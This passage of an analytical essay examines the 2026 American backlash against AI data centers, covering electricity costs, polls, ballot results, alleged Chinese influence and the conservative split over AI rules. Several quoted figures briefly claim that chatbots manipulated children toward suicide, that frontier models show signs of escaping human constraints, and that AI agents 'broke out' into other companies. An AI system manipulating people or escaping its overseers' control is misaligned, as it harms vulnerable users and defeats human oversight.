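Bacon's Rebellion, a Virginia politics blog, made the charge more bluntly, calling criticism of the state's data centers "a clearly coordinated hit job from the left". Murdock (2026), in *Latest Dem hatred is exceeded only by their own hypocrisy*, collected hostile quotations from Democrats and accused them of relying every day on the data centers they condemn. One of his examples is milder than he suggests. James Talarico, the party's Senate candidate in Texas, wanted to stop data centers only "if they can't meet the demands of our communities."

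Democrats had a motive. Egan reports in *Data Centers Are Suddenly Everywhere in Democratic Campaigns* that when Democratic operatives began planning in 2025 for the midterms, they looked for a villain besides Trump. They tried Elon Musk and then Robert F. Kennedy Jr. before many campaigns settled on data centers.

Democratic politicians criticized data centers before Republicans did, according to a Washington Post analysis of politicians' newsletters and social media posts, summarized by FlowingData. Democrats had been negative about data centers since 2025, while Republicans mostly described the benefits until early 2026, when their messages turned negative too.

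That sequence fits about equally well whether Democrats persuaded the country or politicians were responding to people who already disliked the data centers. Companies were proposing far more data centers in the same months, in many more places. Virginia's voters live near the largest cluster of data centers in the world, and they saw three years of construction between the two polls that Geraghty cites.

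### Electricity bills

Moran and the Washington Examiner's *The data center panic is built on distortions, myths, and lies* (2026) goes beyond who spread the complaints and disputes whether they are true. If residents' main objections were false, it would be more plausible that Democrats manufactured the opposition, because somebody would have had to supply the falsehoods.

Moran quotes a Wall Street Journal editorial, which found that average electricity rates nationwide had risen roughly in line with inflation since 2016. The editorial blamed the larger increases in the Northeast and California mostly on climate policies. Geraghty cites a Bloomberg News analysis that compared wholesale prices (what utilities pay for power) with the locations of data centers. It found that electricity near major clusters cost as much as 267 percent more for a single month than five years earlier. But he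 also quotes the energy writer Marc Oestreich, who argues that a large, steady customer lowers everyone's rates by sharing the fixed costs of the grid.

Bloomberg's number is an extreme because it compares prices in the worst-affected places in one month with prices in 2020, when the pandemic had pushed them unusually low. Household bills also cover wires and maintenance, so they rise much less than wholesale prices do.

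Oestreich's argument holds only while the grid has spare capacity. In a hypothetical example, a utility has fixed costs of $100 million a year and sells a billion kilowatt-hours, so its fixed cost per kilowatt-hour is 10 cents. A data center then buys another 250 million kilowatt-hours. If the existing plants and lines can supply them, the fixed cost per kilowatt-hour falls to 8 cents. If the utility has to spend another $50 million a year on new equipment, it rises to 12 cents, unless the data center pays the extra $50 million.

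Official and academic figures include examples of both outcomes. Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the consulting firm Brattle reported in 2025 that electricity prices tended to rise less between 2019 and 2024 in states where demand grew faster. That year, the independent monitor of PJM, the grid that serves Ohio, Virginia, Pennsylvania and all or part of ten other states, calculated that existing and expected data centers had added about $9.3 billion to what customers would pay for one year's guaranteed supply. Virginia's legislative auditors found in 2024 that data centers were paying their full share of current costs, but that their growth could add $14 to $37 a month to a typical household's bill by 2040.

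The complaint about bills is exaggerated for the country as a whole but largely correct for the PJM region, which includes all of Ohio, where much of the 2026 fight took place. Trump also took it seriously. Geraghty quotes his State of the Union address, which announced a "ratepayer protection pledge" that would have technology companies provide their own power. Moran cites the companies' willingness to cover their costs as proof that the worry is overblown, but they agreed to pay after people had complained.

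### Water, noise and jobs

The industry's defenders have a better case on water. Geraghty credits Andy Masley, a former physics teacher, with showing that newspapers and a leading book had badly overstated how much water data centers use. The popular claim that writing one email with AI consumes a bottle of water is wrong. Virginia's auditors found that most data centers in the state used about as much water as a large office building, though a few used far more.

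Moran adds that a golf course uses 30 times as much water as an average data center. Even if that is right, residents vote on particular proposals, which in 2026 were often enormous. Grove City, Ohio, for example, had a measure on its November ballot for developments that would use more than 500,000 gallons a day. The national total is also a poor guide to the effect on a town with a small water system or a dry climate.

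Some objections to data centers are fantasies, such as the online claims Moran describes that the centers hold secret files for tracking the population, or that companies intend to drain aquifers and force people onto rationed power. Other objections are about noise that neighbors can hear. Geraghty reports that residents of Loudoun County, Virginia, compare the constant hum to a hovering helicopter.

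The critics are mostly right about jobs. Ecarma (2026), in *The propaganda campaign to convince you to love data centers*, cites research showing that most of the direct jobs are in construction and end when the building opens. Even a large site typically needs fewer than 200 permanent workers. A town may still collect a lot of property tax.

False beliefs about water could have spread without anyone planning it, and correcting them would not resolve concerns about noise, land and bills. Harvard's Salata Institute reviewed new polling in April 2026 and found that the biggest question for many people was what a data center would do to life in their community (*On data centers, local vibes matter more than electricity prices*, 2026).

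### Who objects

Most Americans opposed having a data center nearby well before the September alarm. The Washington Examiner's *Majority of Americans oppose AI data centers being built in their areas* (2026) reports an early March Gallup survey in which seven in ten respondents opposed one in their area. Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez had not yet announced their bill, though Sanders had called for a moratorium in December. In June the University of Virginia's *Data Center Opinion Project* (2026) surveyed more than 3,200 adults and found 65 percent opposed, including majorities in both parties.

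The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* reports that opposition rose from 49 percent in February and March to 61 percent in June and July. Annenberg's figures are lower than Gallup's partly because a quarter of its respondents said they neither supported nor opposed a local data center.

Two other polls asked similar questions and broke down the answers by party. One is *Opposition to Data Centers Has Grown Sharply Since 2025* by Change Research, which polls mostly for Democrats and progressive groups. The Washington Examiner's *Democrats lead opposition to data centers* reports the other, by Politico and Public First.

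| Poll | When | Democrats opposed | Republicans opposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change Research, local construction | April 2026 | 73–76% | 53–55% |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, local construction | June–July 2026 | 69% | 54% |
| Politico and Public First, within three miles of home | 2026 campaign | 53% of Harris voters | 33% of Trump voters |

Democrats are more hostile to data centers than Republicans in every poll. The third poll is an outlier because it found only a minority of Trump voters opposed. TechRadar reports a larger outlier in the opposite direction, a mid-August survey for Heatmap Pro in which Republican opponents outnumbered supporters by 43 percentage points.

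The 15-point party gap in the Annenberg survey gives a rough idea of how much Democratic persuasion could explain. If Republicans ignored Democratic messages entirely, the gap would be about what those messages had added to opposition among Democrats, and more than half of Republicans would still object for other reasons. That assumption is too simple, because Republicans can pick up a false claim about water without knowing who started it, and they can also defend data centers because Democrats attack them.

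Republicans' support for data centers depends heavily on where they would be built. Change Research found that about half of Republicans supported building data centers nationally, while a majority opposed building one locally. In August The Inquirer (2026), a Philadelphia newspaper, published a poll with the New York Times and Siena University that asked about construction in the United States generally. Six in ten likely Pennsylvania voters opposed it, but just over half of Republicans were in favor. Republicans who want data centers built somewhere else probably did not get that view from a Democratic campaign against AI, since people commonly feel the same way about prisons and landfills.

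Hemingway's own magazine, The Federalist, rejected the idea that the left was behind the opposition. *Opposition To Data Centers Isn’t What The Tech Right Thinks It Is* (August 28, 2026) pointed out that the opposition crossed political lines and told conservatives to stop treating it with contempt. It attributed the opposition to fear of the AI revolution that the data centers would make possible.

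The Annenberg survey suggests that fear of AI doesn't account for the sudden rise in opposition to local data centers, though it may add to that opposition. Opposition rose by 12 points, while expectations about AI's effect on the country did not change significantly. People who used AI heavily were much more hopeful about the technology than people who never used it, but 60 percent of heavy users opposed a local data center, compared with 64 percent of nonusers.

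### Politicians who changed sides

By the summer, governors of both parties had become cautious. Annenberg's researchers noted that Texas, under Republican Greg Abbott, and New York, under Democrat Kathy Hochul, had both paused permits for large data centers. The Texas pause is the hardest to reconcile with the claim, because Abbott is a Trump ally, the state had courted the industry, and it has no Democrats in statewide office who could have pushed him.

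Pennsylvania's Democratic governor, Josh Shapiro, moved in the same direction. Fortune (2025) described his appearance that year at an AI summit in Pittsburgh, which the state's Republican senator had organized and Trump attended, soon after Amazon announced $20 billion of data center campuses in Pennsylvania. Shapiro became less enthusiastic about data centers in 2026, when they became a contentious issue in the governor's race. The earlier support from one of the party's most prominent governors makes it less likely that Democrats had been planning to turn the country against data centers.

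Candidates from both parties used the issue against vulnerable opponents. In Ohio, Democrat Sherrod Brown called Senator Jon Husted "the face of data centers" and beat him, according to Trapnell's *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (2026). The Bulwark's *Politicians Suddenly Notice Everybody Hates Data Centers* reports that in Wisconsin, Republican Tom Tiffany's ads for governor called his opponent "Data Center David Crowley", although Crowley had only wanted data centers to use green energy and union labor. In Florida, Heffernan noted, the Trump-endorsed candidate Byron Donalds promised to protect families from data centers.

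Wisconsin's leading pollster, Charles Franklin, told Pluribus News that the backlash had developed faster than anything else he had seen in 15 years of polling the state. He said that "data centers don't have a partisan friend."

### The votes of November 3

On November 3, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures about data centers, and the industry lost 40 of them. Bonatesta (2026) sorts the results in *Voters favored limiting data center development*, written for the election reference site Ballotpedia. Voters passed 27 measures that restricted or objected to data centers, including five full bans and twelve partial ones. They defeated 13 that would have helped or endorsed the industry.

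| State | Measures | Side that won |
|---|---|---|
| Ohio | 21 | Opponents in all 21 |
| Illinois | 7 | Opponents in all 7 |
| Maine | 4 | Opponents in all 4 |
| Kansas | 3 | Opponents in all 3 |
| California, Florida, Nevada, New Jersey, Wisconsin | 1 each | Opponents in all 5 |
| North Dakota | 1 | Industry |

Many of these places are Republican. Trapnell lists Urbana, Upper Sandusky and Piqua among the Ohio towns that approved outright bans. All three are in counties that Trump won by more than two to one in 2024. So is Wilmington, Ohio, where city leaders asked voters to rezone four parcels for data centers. About 80 percent of voters rejected all four, according to The Highland County Press' *Data centers go 0-for-21 in ballot initiatives around Ohio*.

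Democrats could not have produced that result alone. Trump won about three quarters of the vote in Wilmington's county. If the town's voters split the same way and every Democrat voted no, about 73 percent of Trump voters must also have voted no for the total to reach 80 percent. The town may be less Republican than the surrounding farmland, but even if it had split evenly between the parties, at least 60 percent of Trump voters would have had to vote no.

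The 41 contests are not a fair sample of the country. A measure usually reaches the ballot because a developer has proposed a project or residents have collected signatures, so these were places where people were already upset. Nine of the measures were also nonbinding. But Ohio's opposition extended well beyond the towns that voted. The state already had 125 local moratoriums by election day (Rogelberg, 2026, *Ohio already has 125 local data center moratoriums*). In an October Bowling Green State University poll cited by Trapnell, 71 percent of Ohioans favored a temporary ban on new construction.

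The industry's one win was a small one in Harwood, North Dakota, where residents voted 325 to 105 against stricter reviews for large developments (Greenwood, 2026, *North Dakota town bucks trend by voting in favor of data centers*). The measure would not have affected the multibillion-dollar data center the town had already approved, and the mayor, who opposed the measure, said the result was not a simple verdict on data centers.

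### The campaigns on both sides

National groups on the left have campaigned openly against data centers. Food & Water Action's *The People Have Spoken* urges resistance to the "AI data center frenzy" and emphasizes that its supporters come from both parties. Chapters of the Democratic Socialists of America helped fill public hearings in Arizona, Indiana and Maryland. In Virginia, the teachers' union argued that tax breaks for data centers cost schools $212 per student, one of the claims that provoked a response from the blog Bacon's Rebellion.

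Conservatives have also organized against data centers. Humans First, a conservative group that wants an "America First AI policy", planned a nationwide data center protest for July 18, according to Heffernan. *The unlikely coalition behind the campaign against data centers* (Rosen, 2026) describes unease among rural residents of Republican states. In Sand Springs, Oklahoma, many opponents of a nearby project had voted for Trump three times.

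The industry at first did little to answer the opposition to data centers. In a July column for the Daily Signal, *AI Companies Must Defend Themselves Against Backlash* (2026), Murdock counted 127 bans in 40 states and criticized the companies for their silence. In September he blamed the Democrats for the opposition.

By then the companies' allies were spending heavily. Build American AI, a nonprofit that doesn't have to name its donors, said it had $50 million in reserve, Ecarma reports. A Republican operative and a Democratic operative run it. It belongs to the same network as the super PAC Leading the Future, and the network's backers include Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the software company Palantir. Build American AI's recent advertising focused on Wisconsin, Kansas and Ohio, and some of its posts blamed China-aligned groups for stopping projects.

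The network's ads vary by audience. Some use flags and insist that "America must lead the AI race", while others promise "a more inclusive economy" beside stock photographs of young Black professionals. Ecarma, who writes for Oligarch Watch, a newsletter hostile to the donors, calls the network an influence operation. Most of this is normal political advertising, but the network does conceal its donors. Many advocacy nonprofits on the other side can also keep their donors private.

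The trade association for data centers ran its own television campaign. *Data Centers Strike Back* (Crawford, 2026) traces a commercial that Crawford saw in Washington to a group called Virginia Connects. The group belongs to a national campaign by the Data Center Coalition, whose board includes executives of Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta. It had booked 267 spots on one station for $243,425, and an almost identical commercial, with the state's name changed, was running in Oregon. Anyone could find the sponsor in the station's public files, as Crawford did, but most viewers would have taken Virginia Connects for a local group. PJ Media's story would have been much stronger if Food & Water Action had opposed the projects under a name like that.

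### Amplified anger and manufactured anger

A protest can be genuine even if it has outside help. In *Data Center Dysphoria*, a first-hand account from Pennsylvania, leaders of local environmental nonprofits in the writer's online group supplied a model ordinance, which the writer, a resident, submitted to the township manager. The group also included disillusioned Trump supporters who admired Marjorie Taylor Greene and Thomas Massie. The residents already objected, and the nonprofits made them more effective by sparing them the work of drafting a law.

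If the anger were manufactured, investigators might find payments to protesters, crowds from out of town, or accounts run by people pretending to be neighbors. Complaints would start after organizers arrived in a town and fade when they left. A secret ballot in Piqua is a good check on this because fake accounts and visiting activists can't vote there.

Comparing towns that national groups visited with towns they didn't would help measure how much those groups amplified the opposition. If opposition averaged 80 percent in the visited towns and 70 percent in the others, organizers might have added ten points. That figure would probably overstate their influence, because organizers go where people are already angry.

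Moran's version of the claim is that somebody deceived the voters. A ballot can't rule that out, but the University of Virginia survey provides some evidence. Both Democrats and Republicans most often cited water and power as reasons for their opposition, and Masley's corrections suggest that some of them were misinformed about water. But the researchers also asked people who did not support a local data center what one-time tax rebate would change their minds. The median answer was $10,000, while 22 percent wanted more than $1 million. Hypothetical prices are unreliable, but most of these people were apparently weighing what they would lose against what they might get, which they could do without being lied to.

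The Democrats' own message research is also hard to reconcile with the claim that they manufactured the opposition. In July, *Democrats see pollution as next data center battle line* (Axios, 2026) reported that Climate Power, a communications group with roots in the Democratic policy world, was advising candidates to talk about pollution from data centers. Taft's colleagues had suspected this sort of coordination, but the group did it openly and did not want to stop construction. Its *Research on AI Data Centers, Costs, and Pollution*, from early 2026, found that voters supported data centers by 25 points if they ran on clean energy. In June its pollsters wrote in *Voters hesitant on data centers in their community generally* (Global Strategy Group, 2026) that "serious NIMBY [not in my backyard] concerns have emerged" and recommended pressing for wind and solar power. Five months later, voters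 passed 27 measures, of which 20 were bans or moratoriums and none was about the source of the electricity.

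## The claim that China feeds the opposition

When Moran wrote in PJ Media that Beijing was feeding disinformation about data centers, conservative outlets had been making similar charges since April. That month, the Washington Free Beacon's *Chinese Propaganda Outlets Jump Into Crusade Against Data Centers* reported that state-controlled media in China, Russia and Iran were promoting American campaigns against construction. In June, Eastman (2026) raised the same suspicion about China in Legal Insurrection's *Lawmakers Warn China May Be Fueling US Data Center Backlash*. Bolt (2026) made a stronger charge on August 24 in Townhall's *The CCP Is Fueling America’s War on AI Data Centers*. The article accused the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) of influencing the opposition and endangering America's lead in technology, and its headline also claimed that the campaign was working.

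This claim links the local protests to the wider alarm about AI. The United States and China are competing to build the most capable models, which need data centers, so anyone who slows American construction or research supposedly helps China. The Daily Wire's *The Foreign Influence Operation Telling Americans To Hate Data Centers* argued that a slowdown "only benefits our overseas adversaries", though it granted that Americans had objections of their own. The Washington Examiner's *America’s AI doomers are doing Beijing’s work* made the same argument about people who fear AI itself, after Sanders appeared with two Chinese academics in April to discuss AI's "existential threat".

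Two Democratic senators also thought that Sanders's proposed moratorium would help China. Mark Warner called the bill "idiocy" and John Fetterman called it "China First". They may be right, but a benefit to China doesn't show that China is behind the opposition, any more than Airbus's gain from a strike at Boeing shows that Airbus organized the strike. The charge needs evidence that people working for China spoke up, that Americans noticed, and that some of them changed their minds or joined a campaign as a result.

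### The report behind many of the allegations

Many of the Republican allegations are based on the Bitcoin Policy Institute's *Foreign Influence in the Campaign against American AI*, published in May 2026, according to NOTUS's *Republicans Are Investigating Anti-Data-Center Nonprofits Over Their China Ties*. The institute campaigns for American leadership in computing infrastructure. The report's author, Sam Lyman (a different person from the Federalist writer), previously advised Treasury Secretary Bessent and, before that, was policy director at Riot Platforms, a digital assets and AI infrastructure company. His evidence concerns state media, one pro-Beijing donor and several European donors. It comes from public documents, so others can check it.

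The report's evidence about state media is a comparison of content, with no figures for how many Americans saw any of it. In October 2025 the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN blamed "energy-hungry data centers" for a jump in American power prices, and two Chinese state newspapers ran similar stories in March and April 2026. In WIRED's *China Didn’t Make People Hate Data Centers*, experts doubted the claims about funding, and one said it was "totally normal" for Chinese media in English to pick up American storylines. The outlets publish under their own names, so this is propaganda but not a concealed operation. Sam Lyman does show that they are hypocritical, since the Chinese state pays up to half the energy costs of its own AI data centers.

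The donor is Neville Roy Singham, an American former technology executive who lives in Shanghai and gave about $278 million to six US nonprofits between 2017 and 2023. A 2023 New York Times investigation found that the groups he funds closely follow Chinese government positions. Those groups have supplied roughly a quarter of the budget of CodePink, an antiwar group his wife co-founded. In January 2026, CodePink denounced two Meta data centers by name.

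This is a real link between a donor sympathetic to Beijing and the opposition to data centers. But the $278 million paid for everything the six groups did, mostly before data centers became a national issue. Singham says his wealth came from selling his company. The report's conclusion says that an Indian case "judicially identified" payments to a related network as Chinese government money, but it cites a police chargesheet, which is an accusation rather than a court's finding.

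Singham's groups also fit badly with the theory that Anthropic and the Democrats are behind the alarm. In March, one of their outlets, Peoples Dispatch, published an attack on Anthropic's Claude for its part in the war on Iran.

The largest sums in the report come from European donors, so they are poor evidence of Chinese influence, though Americans can reasonably want to know about foreign money in their politics. The report cites a count showing that six foreign-tied charities, including those of the Swiss billionaire Hansjörg Wyss and the British billionaire Alan Parker, gave more than $2 billion to American advocacy groups for causes of all kinds. By a separate count, 12 groups that oppose data centers received $39 million in foreign money, mainly Swiss, British and Danish. That is about 2 percent of the larger figure, although the two counts come from different organizations and may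 not cover the same donors.

The report does not say whether any of these parties coordinated, but it describes the timing of the Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill as suspicious. They introduced it 107 days after more than 230 organizations signed a letter demanding a moratorium. But Sanders had himself called for a moratorium in December, the month of the letter, and three and a half months is an ordinary interval between a demand and a bill.

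### Fake accounts and their audience

The best evidence that people in China posed as Americans comes from OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026), a June report on two groups of ChatGPT accounts that the company had banned. The first group's operators wrote their prompts in Simplified Chinese and used software that hid their location. They asked for short English comments and comic strips about how data centers raised the price of guaranteed electricity supply, and therefore household bills. Accounts that were probably fake then posted the material on X beside links to genuine news stories. One of their hashtags was #datacentersuccess, even though the material criticized data centers.

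OpenAI thought the operators probably worked for a private Chinese company with provincial governments as clients. This was a real information operation, though that attribution falls short of an order from Beijing. Americans also already had good reason to make the complaint the operators spread, given the PJM grid monitor's $9.3 billion estimate.

Hardly anyone seems to have noticed the campaign. OpenAI found "no evidence of meaningful breakout" beyond the operation's own activity. The second group of accounts, which criticized US tariffs, received the lowest rating on a six-step scale for influence operations, meaning it stayed on one platform and did not spread. OpenAI needs data centers and would benefit from discrediting their opponents, which makes its conclusion that the campaign failed easier to believe. However, the company could see only operators who used ChatGPT. It noted that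 Chinese strategy favors running Chinese models locally, and an operation that did so would leave no trace in OpenAI's records.

Industry groups claimed to see much more. In June, they said they were tracking a barrage of messages that they believed came from bots, according to Axios' *China fueling U.S. data center resistance, AI groups claim* (2026). On August 27, three days after Townhall's article, X disclosed the results of its own search. *China is secretly fueling America's data center rage* (Walker, 2026) reported that X had identified 200,000 suspected Chinese accounts, of which about 200, or one in a thousand, had posted about AI and energy policy. X gave no figures for how many people saw the posts, so the evidence does not show the "fueling" in Walker's headline. Elon Musk, who owns X, also needs data centers for his AI business.

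A calculation with invented numbers illustrates how few people 200 accounts might persuade. If each account posted ten times a day for 100 days and 50 real people saw each post, the posts would get 10 million views. If one view in a thousand turned somebody against data centers, the campaign would persuade 10,000 people, while the 12-point rise in opposition that Annenberg measured represents about 30 million adults. A few viral posts could change the result, but OpenAI found none in the campaign it studied.

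Owen (2026) wrote in *Is China Working Against U.S. Data Centers?*, a commentary for the conservative Heritage Foundation, that CCP-linked actors had "aggressively amplified" American opponents. That fairly describes what they attempted. OpenAI's report also recounts a precedent from 2022, when a Chinese network used fake accounts to attack a rare earths plant that the Australian company Lynas planned to build in Texas. Chinese operators may well target data centers again, and do it better.

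Some activists have had more practical success than the fake accounts. Masley (2026), in *I'm very skeptical that China has played a meaningful role*, reviewed the main reports and called the evidence "pretty weak". He is the former teacher who corrected exaggerated claims about water, so he isn't protecting the protesters. But he conceded that fringe groups in or near Singham's network had begun to pay more attention to data centers and had blocked them in one or two places. This is the strongest evidence that money from a pro-Beijing donor affected an outcome. The Bitcoin Policy Institute had itself counted at least 54 local moratoriums by May, and Ohio alone had 125 by November, so even if those groups decided two of the disputes, other opponents won the rest.

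### What Congress asked for

On September 14, the day Trump said only China was happy about the backlash, Republicans on the House Science Committee posted on social media about an investigation they had already begun. They were examining whether foreign interests were behind the organized campaigns against American data centers. *Trump bashes AI regulations as rift in Congress widens* (Boudreaux, 2026) reported that two of the committee's leaders, Brian Babin and Rich McCormick, reposted the message. The committee does not appear to have named any targets or published any findings by early December.

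Other Republicans in Congress made more specific requests:

- June 4: three leaders of the House Energy and Commerce Committee asked the FBI and White House advisers for a briefing by June 18. They claimed "strong evidence" of Chinese-linked campaigns, according to Portuondo (2026), in *Republicans probe China’s influence in data center opposition*.
- June 10: the Office of Senator Tom Cotton's *Cotton to DOJ* (2026) announced that he had asked the Justice Department to investigate.
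- July 21: House members sent the department a similar letter, which the Office of Representative Gooden (2026) published.
- September 23: Jason Smith, who chairs the House Ways and Means Committee, and John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, urged the tax authorities to examine nonprofits with Chinese links, as Nomani and Mizell (2026), in *China ‘throwing gasoline on the fire’ in AI data centers race*, reported for Fox News.
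- December 3: Representative Pat Fallon wanted the Justice Department to look into a campaign against a $5 billion project in Maryland, according to Zimmermann (2026), in *Rep. Pat Fallon asks DOJ to investigate CCP links*.

The five requests rely on overlapping evidence. TechRadar's *Republicans call on FBI to investigate anti-data center sentiment* notes that the June 4 letter relied on the Bitcoin Policy Institute and on Power The Future, a group that promotes fossil fuels. Gooden's letter also cites the institute. Some coverage treated the requests as findings. *Congress Follows the Money Behind Anti-Data Center Push* (Smith, 2026) ran in RedState under a headline that traced the money to "CCP-Linked Groups", although the lawmakers had asked officials to find out where it led.

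Jason Smith told NOTUS that his committee had "tracked down Chinese money" in groups organizing the protests, and that foreign actors had "sparked" the opposition. The three organizations he had singled out get their money from Singham. Moolenaar was more careful in June, saying that there were "legitimate questions about data centers" and accusing China of exploiting an open debate (House Select Committee on China, *Moolenaar*, 2026).

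As of May, the government had not charged any organization in Singham's network under the Foreign Agents Registration Act, which requires people who do political work for a foreign government to register. Sam Lyman blames a lack of will, but the law covers people who act at a foreign government's request or under its direction, and showing that a group takes instructions from Beijing is much harder than showing that it agrees with Beijing. Matching articles can't prove that a group takes instructions, though prosecutors with access to private messages might be able to.

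### Suspicion of lawful protesters

Ryan Fedasiuk of the right-leaning American Enterprise Institute wants the data centers built but objected to the idea that China was "astroturfing", or faking, the anxiety about AI. He called that idea "the surest path to failure", NOTUS reports. A developer who believes foreign agents invented the complaints has little reason to reduce the noise or pay for the power lines.

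The accusation could also harm people who have done nothing illegal. Jason Smith wanted Bessent to take away the groups' tax exemptions. Nina Olson of the Center for Taxpayer Rights told NOTUS that this would probably require the government to tie the groups to terrorism. She also said that a party that uses the tax agency against its opponents may face the same treatment when it loses power. Many conservatives will remember that the Internal Revenue Service apologized in 2013 for singling out Tea Party groups.

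Police near Philadelphia were already watching data center activists. *You hate data centers*, a Philadelphia Inquirer column by Will Bunch, describes a December 2025 alert from the Delaware Valley Intelligence Center, which is hosted by the city's police and shares intelligence among local, state and national agencies. The Intercept revealed the alert and The Inquirer confirmed it. The alert described domestic violent extremists as "likely interested" in attacking data centers. It also showed that officers were reading activists' social media posts and watching for both vandalism and "more disruptive First Amendment activity."

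The alert was about domestic extremism and predates the main allegations about China, so those allegations did not cause the monitoring. Police had some reason to worry about violence. Bunch mentions reports of shots fired at the homes of Sam Altman and a politician who supported data centers. But the alert put lawful protest on the same watch list as crime, and a suspicion of foreign control would give officers another reason to do that. Karen Feridun, who founded a Facebook group for Pennsylvania opponents of data centers, told Bunch that activists saw the monitoring as intimidation and that it was adding to fears that the data centers would power more surveillance.

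Conservatives made a similar complaint about Hamilton 68, a dashboard that treated many ordinary Americans' accounts as part of Russian influence campaigns. A resident who shares an accurate story about electricity prices could likewise come under suspicion because a Chinese account shared it too.

### The Qiushi essay

In November 2026 Qiushi, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, published *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* The essay warned that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative Chinese outlet, according to a November post on the forum LessWrong.

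The Qiushi essay is evidence against the view that Beijing simply enjoys the alarm about AI, and it makes it more likely that some people there are worried too. Qiushi's main readers are party officials, and a government that saw these fears as a trick to slow down Americans would have little reason to teach them to its own officials. Xue Lan, an academic on Sanders's panel who advises China's State Council, had called the AI race "an inaccurate narrative" in April and argued for cooperation on safety. The Free Beacon and the Bitcoin Policy Institute treated that appearance as part of an influence campaign.

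Worry doesn't necessarily slow Chinese developers, though. The essay doesn't bind any company, and the party's recommendations for its next five-year plan, adopted in October 2025, call for faster AI innovation. The electricity subsidies also encourage Chinese companies to build. A government can fear a technology and still race to develop it because it fears losing the race more. Amodei explains the behavior of American companies the same way. China is also behind at the frontier, so it would gain from any limit that held back the leader first. Its willingness to accept inspections and limits on its own largest training runs would be much better evidence of its intentions than the essay.

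## Conservatives for and against regulating AI

Some of Trump's longtime supporters were asking for strict AI rules well before the September alarm. In April 2026, The Washington Times (2026) ran "Big Tech's big MAGA scam", a column by Amy Kremer, an early Tea Party leader who later founded Women for Trump. In May, Kremer and Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist, joined more than 60 self-described America First leaders in a letter to the White House asking the government to vet the most powerful AI models before their release. More than 30 of the signers were pastors, according to *The MAGA Revolt Against AI Reveals a Deeper Battle Over Authority* (Maginnis, 2026).

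Bannon and Kremer belong to the populist right, conservatives who distrust large technology companies and want to restrain AI. Their main opponents in Trump's movement are the tech right, made up of investors, founders and officials who want to build AI fast with few rules. The two sides had cooperated on the Department of Government Efficiency, which promised traditional conservatives a smaller state and the technologists less red tape. The New Atlantis' *The Tech–Trad Alliance* declared that alliance over within about a year. In September 2025, *The right's looming war over AI* in the Christian magazine WORLD was already calling the rift a "gaping chasm".

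### Work, children and faith

Kremer based her column partly on conversations at the Conservative Political Action Conference in Dallas, where people told her they were worried about data centers, electricity prices and jobs. She wrote that work gives people dignity and purpose as well as pay, and that chatbots had manipulated children into killing themselves. She also listed cyberattacks, help for terrorists and loss of control over AI as threats that could cause human extinction. When Coxon gave the same warning five months later, many conservatives took it for a Democratic theme.

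The fear about jobs draws on the memory of factory closures from the 1980s to the 2000s, according to The American Conservative's *How AI Is Splitting the Right*. Economists usually answer that new work replaces the old, but a populist can reply that much of the work that replaced factory jobs went to other people in other towns. The article describes the populists' labor proposals as vague and attributes this to Republicans' discomfort with the subject. To protect a job from a machine, the government would have to tax, subsidize or forbid something a business wants to do.

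Their proposals for children are more specific, such as limits on minors' access to chatbots. Brad Littlejohn, who advises the socially conservative Alliance for a Better Future, told the magazine that AI was "already inflicting clear harms on the children, workers, and communities in its path." Someone can accept that claim without believing that AI might end humanity.

The religious argument starts from the belief that people have worth because God made them, regardless of what machines can do better. On this view, people may use a machine's help with matters of conscience and moral judgment but may not hand these duties over to it. Many of the populists welcomed *Magnifica humanitas*, Pope Leo XIV's encyclical on AI. The Pope had earlier asked AI builders for "moral discernment", and the investor Marc Andreessen answered with a mocking meme. Chronicles' *MAGA's Transhumanist Tension* treated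 the meme as typical of some technologists' contempt for such appeals.

Bannon's favorite theme is power. In an interview with Blaze Media, he asked "Who controls the country?" and offered two choices, the "tech bros" or the American people. He calls a society ruled by a few rich technology owners "technofeudalism." Buying decisions are a poor substitute for a vote on AI, even though that is how people chose the car and the smartphone. A worker can't opt out of a labor market that AI has changed, and a town can't opt out of its regional power grid.

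Compact's *The AI Apocalypse Is Already Here* treats Americans' mistrust of AI as a sign that they still love liberty, and points out that opinion in China is more favorable. This inference is weak because in Ipsos polls, people in Indonesia, a democracy, are about as hopeful about AI as people in China.

### Bannon and Sanders in Washington, Allen and Lonsdale in Dallas

On September 15, two days after Hemingway spoke on Fox, Bannon and Bernie Sanders addressed the same daylong event in Washington. Both warned of catastrophe and said that AI companies had too much power. According to Shepard and Birnbaum's (2026) Bloomberg report, *AI Fears pair Bernie with Bannon*, Sanders wanted Congress to pass a law, while Bannon thought legislation would be "enormously complicated and take a while" and wanted Trump to use his executive power.

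Bannon's route is faster, but a later president can easily cancel an executive order. It also leaves more to the president's discretion, which is what Hemingway feared. Sanders's route needs votes from both parties, and he complained at the event about how little was happening. The two men's agreement put pressure on Washington, as Curi (2026) noted in *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit*, but it did not produce a common plan.

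Six days earlier, on September 9, the populist and tech wings of the right had debated each other in Dallas. Joe Allen, who covers technology for Bannon's *War Room* program, faced Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale at an event organized by Forum, a debating series for what *AI loses a Dallas debate* (Smith, 2026) calls "the new American right".

Allen described a data center as an "incubator for algorithmic immigrants" who had "already broken out and invaded other companies," evidently meaning the Hugging Face intrusion. For an audience that cared about the border, this was a familiar way to think about AI agents, as strangers who enter without permission and compete for jobs. The comparison also suits the policy in the May letter, since a country vets people before it admits them. But it is misleading, because a company builds its agents, profits from them and can switch them off.

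Ben Smith, editor of the news site Semafor, judged that Allen dominated the debate. He reports no audience vote. He describes the crowd as "hard-right", so Lonsdale was probably at a disadvantage. The debate's date is more informative than its result, because Allen could not have been following a Democratic script that early. Coxon had posted his warning only the day before, and neither Amodei's essay nor the news of Obama's advice had come out.

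### The populists' own capture argument

Kremer also thinks AI companies are trying to make government serve their interests, but by avoiding regulation. In her account, rich technologists saw that they couldn't defeat Trump's movement and decided to take it over, as establishment politicians had done to the Tea Party. They promised to spend hundreds of millions of dollars against candidates who support any guardrails, and they tell voters that regulation would let China win.

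The table sets her argument beside Hemingway's.

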